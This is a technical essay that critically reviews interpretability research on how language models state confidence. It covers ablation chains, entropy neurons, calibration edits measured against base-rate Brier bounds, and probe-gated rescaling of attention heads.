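Separate shares would make $I$ zero and redundant copies would make it positive, so neither can be the main pattern here. The average single effect of 2.0 is 24 per cent of the joint effect, and ten effects of that size would add up to 239 per cent of it.

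The joint effect also has a limit. The replacement outputs come from the run with the true answer, so replacing more of them mostly moves the gap towards its value in that run. The joint reduction of 8.5 is about as large as the effect of the swap.

A chain of components can produce such numbers. Suppose block A adds 1 to the gap, and a later block B adds 2 only if A has added its part. Ablating A shrinks the gap by 3, because B's contribution disappears too, and ablating B shrinks it by 2. These single effects add up to 5, but ablating both blocks shrinks the gap by only 3, because B's contribution is counted in both single effects.

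The joint loss would also be less than the sum if the signal required both A and B independently. Copying outputs in the other direction would distinguish this case from the chain. In the chain, copying A's output from the original run into the run with the true answer would restore all 3 units, because B would respond to it as usual. If the signal required both independently, copying either one alone would restore little. Keeping the top 3,000 connections is a test of this type, but it restores everything at once, so it can't show how any two components combine.

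A component's position in a chain also affects its ranking, because ablating an early component removes everything that later ones add in response. L14H3 is halfway up Llama's 28 layers, below M23, M25 and M27. Its large effect may mean that much of the information passes through it, even if it adds little to the final rating directly.

As the researchers ablated more components in order of rank, each one lowered the gap by less than the one before. They think this confirms a small causal core. But the same pattern would appear if the components formed a chain, because ablating the first few would already remove part of what the others contribute. On PopQA, Qwen's top ten includes eight of the twelve MLP blocks in the last third of the model. Ablating a random eight of those twelve would show how much the selection matters.

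### Neurons that set the sharpness of a prediction

Two of the highest-ranking components, M35 in Qwen and M27 in Llama, are the MLP blocks in their models' last layers. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after them, so they can change the gap either by adding to the logits of particular numbers or by rescaling all logits through the normalisation.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had already found neurons in last-layer MLP blocks that work in the second way. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP block, after the non-linear function, together with the direction it adds to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed some neurons with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model prefers, and called them entropy neurons.

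The unembedding turns GPT-2 small's vectors of 768 numbers into about 50,000 logits, and roughly a dozen directions in those vectors have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons add almost only to these directions. This makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the whole vector and all the logits move closer together.

For example, suppose a vector of length 3 gives two tokens logits of 2 and 0. If a neuron adds 4 in a direction with no direct effect on the logits, the length becomes 5 and the normalisation multiplies both logits by 3/5, giving 1.2 and 0. The leading token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.77 and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.78 bits, but the same token leads.

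To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated single neurons in GPT-2 small over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in the model's prediction error twice, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding its scale fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in other models, up to Llama 2 7B.

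They also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which models default to when the context provides little information.

So particular units outside the attention heads can control one kind of uncertainty, the entropy of the next-token distribution. A search based on direct contributions to the logits would miss these entropy neurons almost completely. However, controlling the entropy isn't the same as detecting that the model may be wrong. When text repeats itself, the heads that continue the earlier sequence use entropy neurons, which keep the model from becoming too sure of the repetition. In that case the neurons adjust the confidence, but the information about the repetition comes from the heads.

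The same mechanism could affect the measure used for stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues subtract the low group's logits from the high group's, which cancels a shift common to all logits but not a change of scale. For example, multiplying averages of 14 and 4 by 3/5 reduces the gap from 10 to 6, although the most probable number stays the same. It is unknown whether this explains any of the effect of M35 or M27, but ablating the two blocks with the normalisation scale held fixed would show whether it does.

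### Calibration gains and the base-rate test

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the ratings by editing the top ten components. They tried mean ablation, using averages from runs with the true answer, and steering. To steer, they averaged the difference between each component's outputs in the two runs, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and subtracted the result. They computed both edits from the selected cases but applied them to all questions, including those the model had answered correctly.

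On PopQA, mean ablation lowered Llama's expected calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018, and steering lowered Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. Steering also worked in Qwen2.5 7B. Its error on PopQA fell to 0.068, about a tenth of the original 0.647, and its error on NQOpen fell to 0.109, about a sixth of the original 0.626.

But constant ratings can be perfectly calibrated, like the earlier signal that gave every answer 0.6. If a share $p$ of a model's answers is correct and it states $p$ every time, its Brier score is

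$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

If a model is often wrong but nearly always confident, any edit that lowers its confidence ratings by about the right amount will improve calibration. Steering subtracts the same vectors on every question, and mean ablation removes any information the ten outputs carried about the particular question, so it isn't obvious how either would improve self-knowledge.

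On PopQA, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved Llama's calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Mean ablation had the lowest calibration error of all, and its Brier score was also 0.161. If Llama answers a fifth of these questions correctly, stating 20 per cent confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.160, so the best-calibrated ratings could be nearly uninformative.

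The ratings at $\alpha = 0.5$ contain some information, since their Brier score of 0.146 is below $p(1-p)$. Well-calibrated ratings can't score above $p(1-p)$, so the mean ablation result implies that $p(1-p)$ is at least about 0.16. This comparison doesn't show whether the original ratings contained just as much information.

One way to approach it is to imagine leaving the model alone and relabelling its ratings. If answers rated 90 are correct 30 per cent of the time, every 90 becomes a 30. This lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap between rating and accuracy, which is at least the square of the average gap. So

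$$\text{Brier after relabelling} \;\le\; \text{Brier} - (\text{calibration error})^2.$$

The last column below, which isn't in the paper, applies this limit to its results.

| Model and dataset | Original calibration error | Original Brier score | Best Brier score after editing | Brier score after relabelling, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.146 | 0.170 |
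| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.453 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.231 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.236 |

In the last three rows, relabelling would do better than the best edit. In the first three, the edit may have made the ratings more informative, but relabelling might also do better than its limit. For Qwen on MMLU, even the best edited ratings score worse than the 0.25 from stating 50 per cent every time.

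Relabelling requires questions with known answers, but perhaps not many, because models use few different ratings. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) reports that Qwen3 32B stated only eight different values on one dataset, and that more than half of its ratings were exactly 95 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues compared their edits with a similar correction, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the ratings. Platt scaling had lower calibration error in all four combinations they tested, at 0.008 to 0.036 compared with 0.020 to 0.103 for the best steering. As long as higher ratings go with higher accuracy, it keeps the ratings in the same order and so can't change the AUROC. Zhao and colleagues say they didn't aim to beat such methods, and they regard the improvement from steering as further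 causal evidence for their circuit. The improvement confirms that the circuit's components influence the ratings, but it isn't evidence that the components contain information about correctness.

Reliability curves, which plot accuracy against stated confidence, could provide such evidence. After the edits, Llama's curves moved much closer to perfect calibration on PopQA and NQOpen, and more gradually on MMLU. A curve that follows the diagonal over a wide range of ratings shows that the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but only if enough answers fall at both ends. If nearly all the answers have ratings around 20, the rest of the curve is based on a handful of questions. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show how well the ratings separate the two.

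### Editing heads only when a probe raises the alarm

A later paper, *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does report AUROC. In its experiment, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B solved mathematics problems and then stated whether they were confident, "yes" or "no". Qwen stated "yes" for 97.5 per cent of its answers.

They trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers with a "yes" from correct ones with a "yes", using the residual stream between the answer and the confidence value. When the probe gives a probability $s$ of at least 0.5 that the answer is wrong, the method rescales the output $z_h$ of each head in the next four layers:

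$$z'_h = \big(1 + (g_h - 1)\,s\big)\, z_h$$

Below 0.5, the heads stay as they are. Each head has its own coefficient $g_h$. With $g_h = 0.2$ and $s = 0.9$, for example, the head keeps 28 per cent of its output. The coefficients were trained to change "yes" to "no" on wrong answers and keep "yes" on correct ones.

| Result at the last token before the rating | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
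| Calibration error | 0.219 → 0.117 | 0.263 → 0.169 |
| AUROC | 0.665 → 0.903 | 0.768 → 0.817 |
| Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | 82.2% | 52.5% |
| Correct answers changed from "yes" to "no" | 10.8% | 11.6% |

Applying the method at several tokens before the rating lowered Qwen's calibration error further, to 0.092, and changed only 5.1 per cent of the correct answers. These ratings pass the base-rate test because their AUROC is above 0.5, the value a constant rating would have.

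The additional discrimination, however, comes from the probe, which was trained on problems with known answers and determines when to intervene. The heads only provide a way to put the probe's output into the model's reply. Li and colleagues don't claim to have found the heads that matter, although their training kept most coefficients near 1. Since they adjusted no MLP blocks, their result shows that adjusting heads can effectively change stated confidence, whether or not the model computes it there.
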